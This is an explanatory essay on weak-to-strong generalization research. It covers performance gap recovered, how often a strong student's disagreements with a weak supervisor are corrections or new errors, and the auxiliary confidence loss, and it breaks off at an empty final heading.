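# When a strong student model contradicts its weak supervisor

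## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model on answers from a less capable one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for a problem people may face, that of training models whose work they cannot fully check. Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters judge a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works only while the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of very complicated code. A developer would need training labels for whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, and whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, but human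 reviewers could not reliably judge any of these.

Supervising a model whose answers no person can check is hard to study directly, because experimenters can't score the results either. Earlier work mostly used theory and toy problems, or had people supervise models weaker than themselves. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team replaced the human supervisor with a small model and had it supervise a much larger one. Both models worked on questions that people can answer, so the experimenters had the correct answers (the ground truth) and could see what the large model learned from the small one.

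### Three training runs

The models in these experiments are pretrained, meaning they have learned to predict text from a very large corpus but have not yet been trained for a particular task. Finetuning continues their training on a smaller dataset for one task.

1. Finetune a small pretrained model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split the dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and had it answer the questions in the second. Its answers there, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
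2. Finetune a large pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student. If the training uses the ordinary loss and no added method, it is naive finetuning.
3. Finetune the same large model on ground truth instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do at this task when its labels are good.

A weak label can be soft or hard. If the task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, a soft label is the supervisor's probability that it is correct, say 0.7, and a hard label is only the verdict, "correct". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks and hard labels for chess, where each label was the single move that the supervisor rated most likely.

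To score the student they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes a small experiment with image classifiers. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 model that classified 56.6% of test photographs correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a much better vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student reached 74.9% when trained on ground truth labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ground truth accuracy that the student closes when trained on the supervisor's labels. Here it is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) =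 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor, 1 means that it did as well as it would have with ground truth labels, and a negative value means that it did worse than its supervisor.

A less accurate student can have a higher PGR if it has less to recover. In the same experiment, a student built on a smaller version of DINO scored only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was about 58%, higher than the more accurate student's. A narrow gap also makes PGR sensitive to small changes in accuracy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports accuracies of 83.8% for a small supervisor and 93.4% for the strong ceiling on a set of science questions. With a gap of 9.6 points, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes its PGR by more than ten points.

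All three accuracies in the formula require ground truth, so nobody could compute a PGR in the situation the experiment represents, where people oversee a model on questions they cannot answer. Burns and colleagues also checked students against ground truth many times while developing their methods, which a real overseer could not do. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of development.

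### Why the student would contradict its labels

Naive finetuning trains the student to reproduce the weak labels, and it does so quite literally. Take a yes/no question, and let q be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and p the student's. The ordinary loss, cross-entropy, is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p equals q. With a soft label of 0.7, a student that also outputs 0.7 incurs a loss of 0.61. A student that outputs 0.05, in effect a confident "no", incurs 2.11. If the true answer happens to be "no", the second student is right, and training pushes it back towards the wrong label anyway. Nothing in the loss refers to the truth.

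But a student can only beat its supervisor by disagreeing with it. If the two gave the same answer to every test question, they would have the same accuracy and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues expect that naive finetuning on unlimited data would produce this perfect imitation. So the method works only if the student, though trained to match the supervisor's labels, departs from them in ways that make it more accurate.

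They answer that the labels do not have to teach the student the task. A model that can write complicated code, they argue, should already have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak supervisor then only needs to elicit that ability. On this account, a large set of mostly correct labels indicates which task the student should perform, and the student performs it using abilities from pretraining, even on examples the supervisor labeled incorrectly. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the research, describes the hope that the student will generalize according to the supervisor's "underlying intent". In practice, the training sets are finite and the training is short (two passes over the data for the language tasks), so the student never comes close to imitating the supervisor perfectly.

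The idea that weak labels bring out an ability the strong model already has started as an intuition, and the original experiments support it only indirectly. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models could do many of the language tasks about as well from five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after finetuning on ground truth, so those models already had much of the ability. They also fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer off a model's internal activations. With probes trained on ground truth labels, average accuracy was 72% on the untouched model and 78% on a model first finetuned on weak labels. Full finetuning on ground truth gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the correct answers easier to read out. An overseer could not obtain the 78%, since the probe itself needed correct labels, but the result is what one would expect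 if the idea is right.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by varying the amount of pretraining. They used hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in pretraining) from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, but after a transition during pretraining, students from later checkpoints succeeded. Success also correlated with how far the model represented concepts as linear directions in its activations, which fits the probe result.

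Yao and colleagues support this with a theorem about a much simpler learner, on a task where the right answer depends on a single direction in high-dimensional data. If the learner starts from random weights, and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, it learns practically nothing about a sufficiently hard concept, even from correct labels, so it does worse than any supervisor that is better than chance. If pretraining has already placed it close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels moves it closer, until the systematic bias in those labels stops the improvement. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theorists have derived weak-to-strong gains without pretraining, under particular assumptions about the models, but their own claim is about how the effect arises in large language models. For those models, I think the checkpoint results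 are the best evidence for the elicitation answer.

### What naive finetuning achieved

The main 2023 experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margins varied widely.

The best results came from 22 standard natural language processing (NLP) datasets, which Burns and colleagues turned into yes/no questions on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

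On chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best move in a position, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could exceed 40% when the student was only somewhat larger than the supervisor, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew, the reverse of the NLP trend. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without finetuning. Such a student may still have a positive PGR because it beat its supervisor, even though training on the weak labels made it worse at the puzzles.

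The third task, reward modeling, was the closest to how companies train assistants and had the worst results. A reward model predicts which of two responses a human rater would prefer, and RLHF uses its predictions as the training signal. On the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that naive human supervision would not be enough for models beyond human level. In some settings they recovered more of the gap by adding other methods, such as an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer.

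Their summary that students "consistently outperform their weak supervisors" holds for the settings they tried, but not in all settings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports tests on photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, which made the test images unlike the training images. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

Preference data has stayed difficult too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same three-run setup at Anthropic, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of Claude agents that searched for new methods reached 0.97 on the same task. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's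 production training system, accuracy improved by half a point, which is within the noise.

### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues named two main ways in which a small model is a poor substitute for a human overseer. Both could make the results look better than they would be under human supervision.

The first concerns imitation. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. It has no comparable training in predicting the output of a small language model. So a future student might easily learn to answer as the human rater would, whereas the students of 2023 copied only some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which imitation was trivial. They added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict ("I think this is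 correct" or "incorrect") and asked the student for its own. Average PGR under naive finetuning dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. A future model would have to work out what the human thinks, but the result still shows that the gains from naive finetuning depend on the supervisor being hard to imitate. Nobody has established that human raters will be hard to imitate.

The second difference is that the pretraining data already contains human-level answers. Simple science questions like those in the NLP datasets very likely appear in some form in GPT-4's training text, and the chess models were pretrained on games between players rated 1800 or higher. The weak labels may therefore only have had to bring out answers that were more or less in the student's pretraining data already. That data would contain no examples of abilities beyond the human level, which could make them harder to elicit.

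The AlexNet experiment tested this second worry. DINO had never seen a category label before the experiment, so it could not have learned the answers in pretraining, yet the two students recovered 42% and 58% of their gaps. This is decent evidence that a student does not need to have seen the task's answers in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about superhuman abilities, because people can sort photographs into familiar categories well.

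## Corrections, new errors and copied errors

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares accuracies, so it measures only the net effect of a student's disagreements with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is right on 90% of examples and the student on 91%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses these numbers for two versions of a classifier and shows that they could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of examples. In every hundred examples, the student corrects one label and adds no errors if they disagree on 1%, but corrects ten and adds nine errors if they disagree on 19%. The PGR is the same in both cases, but an overseer has good reason to trust the student's disagreements in the first and very little in the second.

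### Outcomes on one example

If a question has two possible answers, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | both right | new error |
| **Supervisor wrong** | correction | copied error |

Engineers who update deployed models face the same four cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which compares an old model with its replacement, calls a correction a "positive flip" and a new error a "negative flip".

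Agreement here depends only on each model's preferred answer, not its confidence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this is a crude measure. Two models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreeing, although their outputs are almost identical, while two that give it 0.99 and 0.51 count as agreeing.

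An error counts as "copied" when the student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor, whatever the cause. The student may have learned the mistake from the weak labels, or it may have made the same mistake without them. Some overlap arises by chance. On a two-answer task, if the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will give the same wrong answer on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of examples.

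Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this. They take the share of examples on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, subtract the share expected by chance, and divide by the largest excess possible:

error consistency = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

They found that consistency between image classifiers trained on the same photographs was far above chance, and higher than between people. Consistency between the classifiers and people was close to zero in two of their experiments. Two networks can therefore share many errors even if neither learned from the other's answers, so a count of copied errors will overstate how many errors the student learned from its supervisor's labels.

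When a question has more than two possible answers, there is a fifth outcome, in which the supervisor and student give different wrong answers. In a chess puzzle, for example, they may choose different losing moves. This disagreement is neither a correction nor a new error. Error consistency treats it as agreement because it records only whether each model was right. Goel and colleagues object that two models that are always wrong would then count as perfectly consistent, even if their answers always differed. Their own measure treats different wrong answers as a disagreement. That is the better choice for weak-to-strong training too, since a student that replaces one bad move with another has not copied the supervisor's error.

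### What disagreement does to accuracy

Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's, and D the share of examples on which they disagree, all on the same set of examples. The student starts level with its supervisor, gains a point for every correction and loses one for every new error:

s = w + corrections − new errors

On a two-answer task, every disagreement is one or the other. If q is the share of disagreements that are corrections, then corrections make up qD of all examples and new errors (1 − q)D, so

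s = w + qD − (1 − q)D = w + D(2q − 1)

Disagreement therefore helps only if q is above one half. If w = 0.70 and D = 0.20, the student's accuracy is 0.90 when every disagreement is a correction, 0.80 when q = 0.75, and 0.50 when every disagreement is a new error. With a strong ceiling of 0.90, these three students have PGRs of 1, 0.5 and −1, although they all contradict their supervisor equally often.

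When a task has more than two possible answers, the student can be more accurate than its supervisor even if q is below one half. Both models are wrong in some disagreements, which leaves accuracy unchanged, so the student gains whenever corrections outnumber new errors. For example, suppose 40% of disagreements are corrections, 20% are new errors, and both models are wrong in the other 40%. A student with D = 0.20 then gains four percentage points in accuracy.

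Goel and colleagues report enough data to calculate q for real models. They trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the two-answer language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, and the strong models scored 86.3% after finetuning on ground truth. At least one of the two was right on 89.2% of examples. These strong models therefore corrected the supervisor on 10.0% of examples and made new errors on 2.9%, so q was about 0.78. Even after training on correct answers, the strong models were wrong in more than a fifth of their disagreements with the supervisors.

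Goel and colleagues trained students on weak labels with a version of the confidence loss, and these students scored 82.5%. On examples where the supervisor was wrong and the ground-truth model right, the students corrected the supervisor 71.9% of the time. They were right on only 42.2% of the examples where the supervisor was right and the ground-truth model wrong, so they made a new error more often than not when the strong model's own tendency went against a correct label.

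### What the agreement rate can show

Anyone can measure D without ground truth by counting the examples on which the two models differ. The agreement rate, A, is 1 − D. To see what it reveals, compare it with the supervisor's accuracy. The supervisor is right on the examples that both models get right, plus the student's new errors. The two models agree on the examples that both get right, plus the copied errors. Subtracting one from the other gives

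A − w = copied errors − new errors

This holds for any number of possible answers. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, copied errors must make up at least the difference. In the example with w = 0.70 and A = 0.80, the two models give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of examples, however good the student is. Burns and colleagues concluded from this reasoning that their naively finetuned students imitated some of the supervisor's errors, since agreement was often noticeably above w.

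If a student's agreement with its supervisor is lower than the supervisor's accuracy, the student's rate of new errors is at least the difference. Suppose a supervisor is right on 95% of examples and the student disagrees with it on 12%. The supervisor is wrong on only 5%, so the student can correct it on at most 5%. The student therefore makes new errors on at least 7%, and its accuracy is at most 0.95 + 0.05 − 0.07 = 0.93. In general, a student is less accurate than its supervisor if its disagreement rate is more than twice the supervisor's error rate, so the threshold in this example is 10%. If the student disagrees on between 5% and 10% of examples, it must make some new errors but may still be more accurate than the supervisor.

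The rule is strict only when the supervisor is accurate. When w = 0.70, the threshold is 60%, so a student could contradict its supervisor on half of all examples and still be below it. For the weak supervisors that motivate this research, a high disagreement rate is rarely enough to show that the student is doing badly.

Both bounds also depend on w, and a small error in w can change the conclusion. If the supervisor in the last example is right on 94% of examples instead of 95%, the threshold rises to 12%, and the same student may have lost no accuracy. Without ground truth, human overseers would have to estimate their own accuracy, perhaps from easier questions, where they make fewer mistakes.

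Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, prove an identity that shows what else is missing. They wanted to estimate a model's accuracy from how often other models agree with it. With the student as the model under test and the supervisor as the check, their result for two answers becomes

s = A + (1 − w) − 2 × copied errors

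With A = 0.80 and w = 0.70, the student's accuracy is 1.10 minus twice the share of copied errors. That gives 0.90 if copied errors make up 10% of examples and 0.50 if they make up 30%, the same range as before. So an overseer who knows A and w still needs the share of copied errors, which is as hard to observe as q. For more than two answers, Chen and colleagues can prove only an upper and a lower bound, because two models that are both wrong may give different answers.

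### The same answers with different truths

The example below shows why the labels and predictions alone cannot determine q. The supervisor and the student answer ten yes/no questions and disagree on the last two. In the outcome row, R means both are right, E means a copied error, C means a correction and N means a new error.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
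| Weak label | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Student's answer | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| True answer | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Outcome | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | E | C | C |

Both disagreements are corrections, so q = 1. The supervisor is right on seven questions and the student on nine. Now keep every label and every student answer, and change only the true answers:

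| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak label | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Student's answer | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| True answer | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Outcome | R | R | R | R | R | E | E | E | N | N |

Both disagreements are now new errors, so q = 0. The supervisor is still right on seven questions, but the student is right on only five. An overseer who sees only the first two rows cannot tell which table is real. Knowing that the supervisor is 70% accurate, or that the correct answer is "yes" six times out of ten, wouldn't help, because both facts are true in both tables. The models' confidences could also be identical in the two cases, so they wouldn't help unless the overseer also assumed something about how confidence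 relates to being right.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general result of this kind. The result assumes unlimited questions with correct answers from one source and unlimited questions without answers from another. Without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy on the second source only if other assumptions already fix how likely each answer is to be true for each question there. So no method of estimating accuracy works in every situation. Each relies on an assumption about how the two sources differ and may fail where that assumption is false.

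Predictions alone still limit how accurate both models can be, because at least one must be wrong whenever their answers differ. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least D. If they disagree on 20% of examples, they cannot both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this logic to build an alarm for language models that grade other models' work. Someone specifies how accurate the graders must be, and the alarm goes off if their pattern of disagreement makes it impossible for all of them to meet that requirement, so it never produces a false alarm.

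In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), the graders' disagreements over just 25 comparisons of model outputs were enough to show that they could not all be more than 46% accurate on each of the three possible verdicts. But this does not show which grader is at fault, which is the main question for a student and its supervisor, since one of them is expected to be wrong fairly often. According to the same paper, logical consistency can also never reveal an error on which the models agree, so it would miss the three copied errors in the second table.

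An overseer can learn more only by adding assumptions or true answers. For example, *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the predictions of several classifiers and assumes a form of independence between them. Burns and colleagues listed estimating errors reliably without labels as an open problem in weak-to-strong training.

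### The average disagreement and the individual one

Whether q is above one half depends on the disagreements as a whole, and knowing q does not show whether the student is right on a particular one, such as question 9. Someone who could correctly judge every disagreement would also know q. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction between estimating a model's accuracy and finding the particular examples it gets wrong, and they call the second task more challenging.

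Their appendix illustrates the difference with a case of four examples. One model is right on two of the four, and a second model agrees with it on two of the four, so the agreement rate equals the first model's accuracy. But the comparison is a poor way to find errors. One of the two disagreements falls on an example the first model got right, and one of the first model's two errors goes undetected because the second model makes the same mistake.

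A training method that lets the student keep its own answers improves accuracy if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. If q is 0.75, accuracy goes up even though a quarter of the disagreements are new errors. But a person who has to act on one answer knows only that the student has a 75% chance of being right, unless something distinguishes this disagreement from the others. That may not be enough to decide whether a piece of code is safe to run.

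If an overseer could recognize each new error and restore the supervisor's label, the identity gives a final accuracy of w + qD. With w = 0.70, D = 0.20 and q = 0.75, that is 0.85, against 0.80 for the student alone. With q = 0.50, the student alone is no more accurate than its supervisor, but restoring those labels would still raise accuracy to 0.80. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, always choosing the correct answer when either the supervisor or the ground-truth model had it would give 89.2% accuracy, 2.9 points above the strong ceiling. A student that kept its supervisor's correct labels could therefore, in principle, have a PGR above 1.

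An overseer could also consider q for a group of similar questions. Suppose a student disagrees with its supervisor on 150 science questions and 50 legal ones. If 135 of the science disagreements and 10 of the legal ones are corrections, overall q is 0.725, and keeping all of the student's answers yields a net gain of 90 correct answers. Keeping the student's answers only on the science questions yields a net gain of 120. But the overseer would need to know q for each subject, and the two tables could just as well contain only legal questions.

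## The auxiliary confidence loss

Naive finetuning pulls a student's answer towards the weak label wherever the two differ, even when the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues designed the auxiliary confidence loss to weaken that pull. It adds the student's current answer to the training signal, so a student that already leans towards "yes" is still partly trained towards "yes" when the weak label is "no".

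### Two ways to write the loss

Take one yes/no question. Let p be the student's probability of "yes" and u the weak label. The student's hardened answer, h, is a flat verdict: 1 if p is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. If CE(p, u) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a student at p with the label u, the new loss is

loss = (1 − α) · CE(p, u) + α · CE(p, h)

The first term is the naive finetuning loss. The second penalizes the student for low confidence in its own predictions. The weight α sets the balance between them, and α = 0 gives naive finetuning.

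Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so averaging the two losses gives the same result as averaging the two labels first:

loss = CE(p, (1 − α)u + αh)

For example, suppose the weak label is 0.2, the student predicts 0.7, t is 0.5 and α is 0.5. The two terms of the first form are 1.03 and 0.36, which average to 0.70. In the second form, the mixed label is 0.6, and the loss against it is also 0.70. The second form is easier to reason with because it is the ordinary loss with an edited label.

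Hardening discards the student's degree of confidence. With t at 0.5, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 both give h = 1 and change the label by the same amount. So the loss pushes the student to become more confident, but it doesn't give more weight to disagreements with the supervisor in which the student is already more confident.

Burns and colleagues used a maximum α of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They raised α linearly from zero to its maximum over the first 20% of training. They reset the threshold for every batch (the group of examples used for one training update) so that exactly half of the batch fell above it.

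### One disagreement at different weights

The weak label is still 0.2, the student's prediction is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. The supervisor's answer is therefore "no" and the student's is "yes", so h = 1 and the target is 0.2(1 − α) + α.

| α | Target | Effect on a student at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | falls towards "no" |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | falls towards "no", slightly more weakly |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | falls a little but stays at "yes" |
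| 0.75 | 0.80 | rises, becoming more confident in "yes" |

At α = 0.1 the target is on the supervisor's side of the threshold. As the student moves towards it, p drops below 0.5, h flips from 1 to 0, and the target falls further, to 0.18. The student's answer is then the same as the supervisor's. At α = 0.5 the student keeps its original answer, because p reaches the target of 0.6 before it reaches the threshold.

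In general, a "yes" survives if the target stays above the threshold:

(1 − α)u + α > t, which rearranges to α > (t − u)/(1 − u)

Here the right-hand side is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The matching condition for a student that answers "no" is α > (u − t)/u.

A student's "yes" is hardest to preserve when the weak supervisor gives "yes" zero probability (u = 0). The condition then becomes α > t, so with a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.75, no weak label can overturn the "yes". At α = 0.5, the "yes" survives any weak label except u = 0, though sometimes only narrowly. For example, a weak label of 0.02 gives a target of 0.51.

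The condition depends on the weak label, the threshold and α, but not on which answer is true. If the correct answer to the question is "no", the loss reinforces the student's new error as strongly as it would have reinforced a correction. Using the loss therefore assumes that the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor.

Which side of the threshold the student starts on therefore determines the outcome. At α = 0.5 and with a weak label of 0.2, a student that starts at 0.7 settles at 0.6, but one that starts at 0.4 gets a target of 0.1. The loss also sharpens agreements, even when both models are wrong. If the weak label is 0.8 and the student is at 0.7, the target is 0.9, which is more confident than either.

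### What decides which disagreements survive

The calculation assumes that the student's answer to one question can change independently of its other answers. In practice, every answer depends on the same weights, so an update on one question changes the student's answers to others. Many disagreements appear or disappear because of training on other questions.

The warm-up matters for the same reason. In the worked example, the student's answer prevails over the weak label only once α exceeds 0.375, which happens 10% of the way through training if the maximum is 0.75 and 15% of the way through if it is 0.5. With two passes over the data, the warm-up ends about 40% of the way through the first pass, so the student first sees the remaining questions with α already at its maximum. Its answers to them come from pretraining and from what the earlier labels have taught it. If those labels have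 taught it one of the supervisor's habitual mistakes, it will make that mistake on the new questions too, and the auxiliary loss will have no disagreement to preserve.

Some kind of warm-up seems necessary because the student starts with no training on the task. Its early answers may have little to do with the question, and a high α would reinforce them anyway.

The moving threshold, set at the middle of the batch, also prevents a student from satisfying the second term perfectly by answering "yes" to everything with full confidence. Suppose the student's probabilities for a batch of four questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would harden all four to "yes". A threshold of 0.75 hardens the first two to "yes" and the last two to "no", so the student's hardened answer to the third question pushes it towards "no" even though its probability of 0.7 leans towards "yes".

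Whether the student's "yes" survives depends on the threshold t. If the supervisor is certain of "no" and α is at its highest, the target is 0.75. That is high enough for the "yes" to survive if t is 0.5, but not if most of the batch has high probabilities and t has risen to 0.8.

The threshold is set using one fact about the true answers, that half of them are "yes". Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to make this roughly true, but it still holds only on average. In a batch of 32, the number of true "yes" answers typically differs from 16 by two or three, so even a perfect student would get two or three wrong hardened answers per batch. They report that the balancing had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and pairs of models, but significantly improved results in a few settings.

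An even split causes errors on unbalanced data. If only 3 of 32 answers were truly "yes", it would turn 13 of a perfect student's correct "no" answers into "yes". Burns and colleagues say that the threshold should then come from the proportions in the weak model's predictions. They also report negative results with "confidence losses" when the classes were highly imbalanced or when they left out the rebalancing. They were discussing simpler confidence penalties, so the remark may not cover the main loss. But with either loss, if nothing constrains the proportions, a student rewarded for confidence can easily give the more common answer every time.

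### Accuracy on the language tasks

The auxiliary confidence loss helped most when the gap between the models was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR across the 22 language datasets rose from about 25% under naive finetuning to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues describe this as a GPT-2-level supervisor bringing GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance. On many datasets, the student nearly matched the strong ceiling even with the smallest supervisor. The loss also lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor, mainly because the student copied fewer errors.

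For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. On some datasets it made little difference or lowered accuracy, for example where supervisor and student were close in size, or where larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on ground truth. These exceptions make sense if the loss depends on the student being more accurate than its supervisor, because a student that is barely better gains little from keeping its own answers.

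These results are the best case for the method, and Burns and colleagues got the gain for GPT-4 without tuning on that model. But an overseer without ground truth could not tune α as they did, and choosing α means deciding how far to trust the student. The gain is also specific to the language tasks. Their best method for chess was bootstrapping through models of intermediate size, and for reward modeling it was additional finetuning on the unlabeled text of the conversations.

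### Earlier methods

Each part of the loss has a predecessor in work on learning from scarce or unreliable labels. Burns and colleagues call the method closely related to conditional entropy minimization, which Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2004 for semi-supervised learning, where only some training examples have labels. Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. It is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so minimizing it on the unlabeled examples pushes the model to commit to an answer.

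The second term of the confidence loss behaves similarly to entropy. With the threshold at 0.5, it equals −log of the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is also highest at p = 0.5 and zero at certainty. The two differ most when the student is undecided. Near p = 0.5, entropy has almost no gradient, whereas the second term's gradient is at its largest.

The hardening step comes from Dong-Hyun Lee's 2013 pseudo-label method, which treats the model's most probable answer to an unlabeled example as the true label during training. Mixing this answer with a label from another source resembles a 2014 method by Scott Reed and colleagues for training on noisy labels, in which the target combines the given label with the model's own prediction. They called it bootstrapping, although it involves a single model rather than a chain of models.

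Weak-to-strong training is harder than older semi-supervised training, in which some examples have correct labels that anchor the model's guesses about the rest. In weak-to-strong training, every label comes from the supervisor, and the supervisor's errors tend to depend on the question. Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than random ones.

### Variants that did worse

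Burns and colleagues tried several other ways to make the student confident or to loosen its fit to the weak labels. They did not fully tune these methods, and they warn that some might work with more effort.

The simplest variants dropped the hardened answer and rewarded only distance from 0.5, using either −(p − 0.5)² or the entropy. Both helped in early tests with linear probes, but they generally did worse than the main loss with full finetuning.

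A product loss replaced the averaged target with one proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. In the worked example, "yes" gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and "no" gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the target for "yes" is 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. Unlike the main loss, this one accounts for how confident the student is. A student at 0.99 with the same weak label gets a target of 0.96, so the label hardly moves it. But the target is always on the supervisor's side of the student's current prediction, so with enough training on a single example, the student would eventually adopt the supervisor's answer. In preliminary tests on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat naive finetuning but performed poorly compared with the main loss.

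Using the geometric mean instead of the product gave no improvement. This is probably because, algebraically, the geometric mean puts the target halfway between student and supervisor on the log-odds scale. The student therefore stops changing only when it matches the weak label, as it would under naive finetuning.

Burns and colleagues also tried general-purpose ways to stop the student from fitting the labels too closely. They found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or dropout, from updating only a small part of each layer's weights, or from an existing loss function for noisy labels. This makes it more likely that the gain from the confidence loss came from the student's own answers rather than just from weakening the supervisor's influence.

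### A comparison on other language models

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports a test outside OpenAI. The student was Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Its supervisors were GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B, which is much closer to the student. The three tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense questions about a short text (CosmosQA), all from the original 22. The comparison also includes the product loss and an adaptive loss that first appeared in work on image models. The figures are accuracies in percent.

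| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Product loss | Adaptive loss | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 62.8 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 67.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 89.9 |
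| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 89.7 |

The confidence loss beat naive finetuning in four of the six rows and made almost no difference in one. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it left the student less accurate than the supervisor, with a PGR of about −11%. In that row, new errors must have outnumbered corrections by 2.7 points.

That failure is a problem for the method, because the original experiments suggest that the loss should help most when the gap is wide. The gap on BoolQ was 25 points, and the strong ceiling shows that Qwen-14B could do the task. But the naive student was only one point better than its supervisor, so the weak labels had not brought out that ability. The loss would therefore have reinforced mostly bad answers. If this explanation is right, whether the loss helps depends on how well the student is already doing during training, not just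 on how high its ceiling is.

None of the gains came near the jump from 25% to 80%. The best PGR for the confidence loss was 61%, on SciQ with GPT-2, against 46% for naive finetuning. The product loss, which Burns and colleagues had found clearly inferior, did about as well as the main loss in five rows and better in the sixth. The comparison covers only three datasets and one student, so it cannot show which loss is better, but it suggests that the original ranking may not carry over to other models.

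### An adaptive weight for image models

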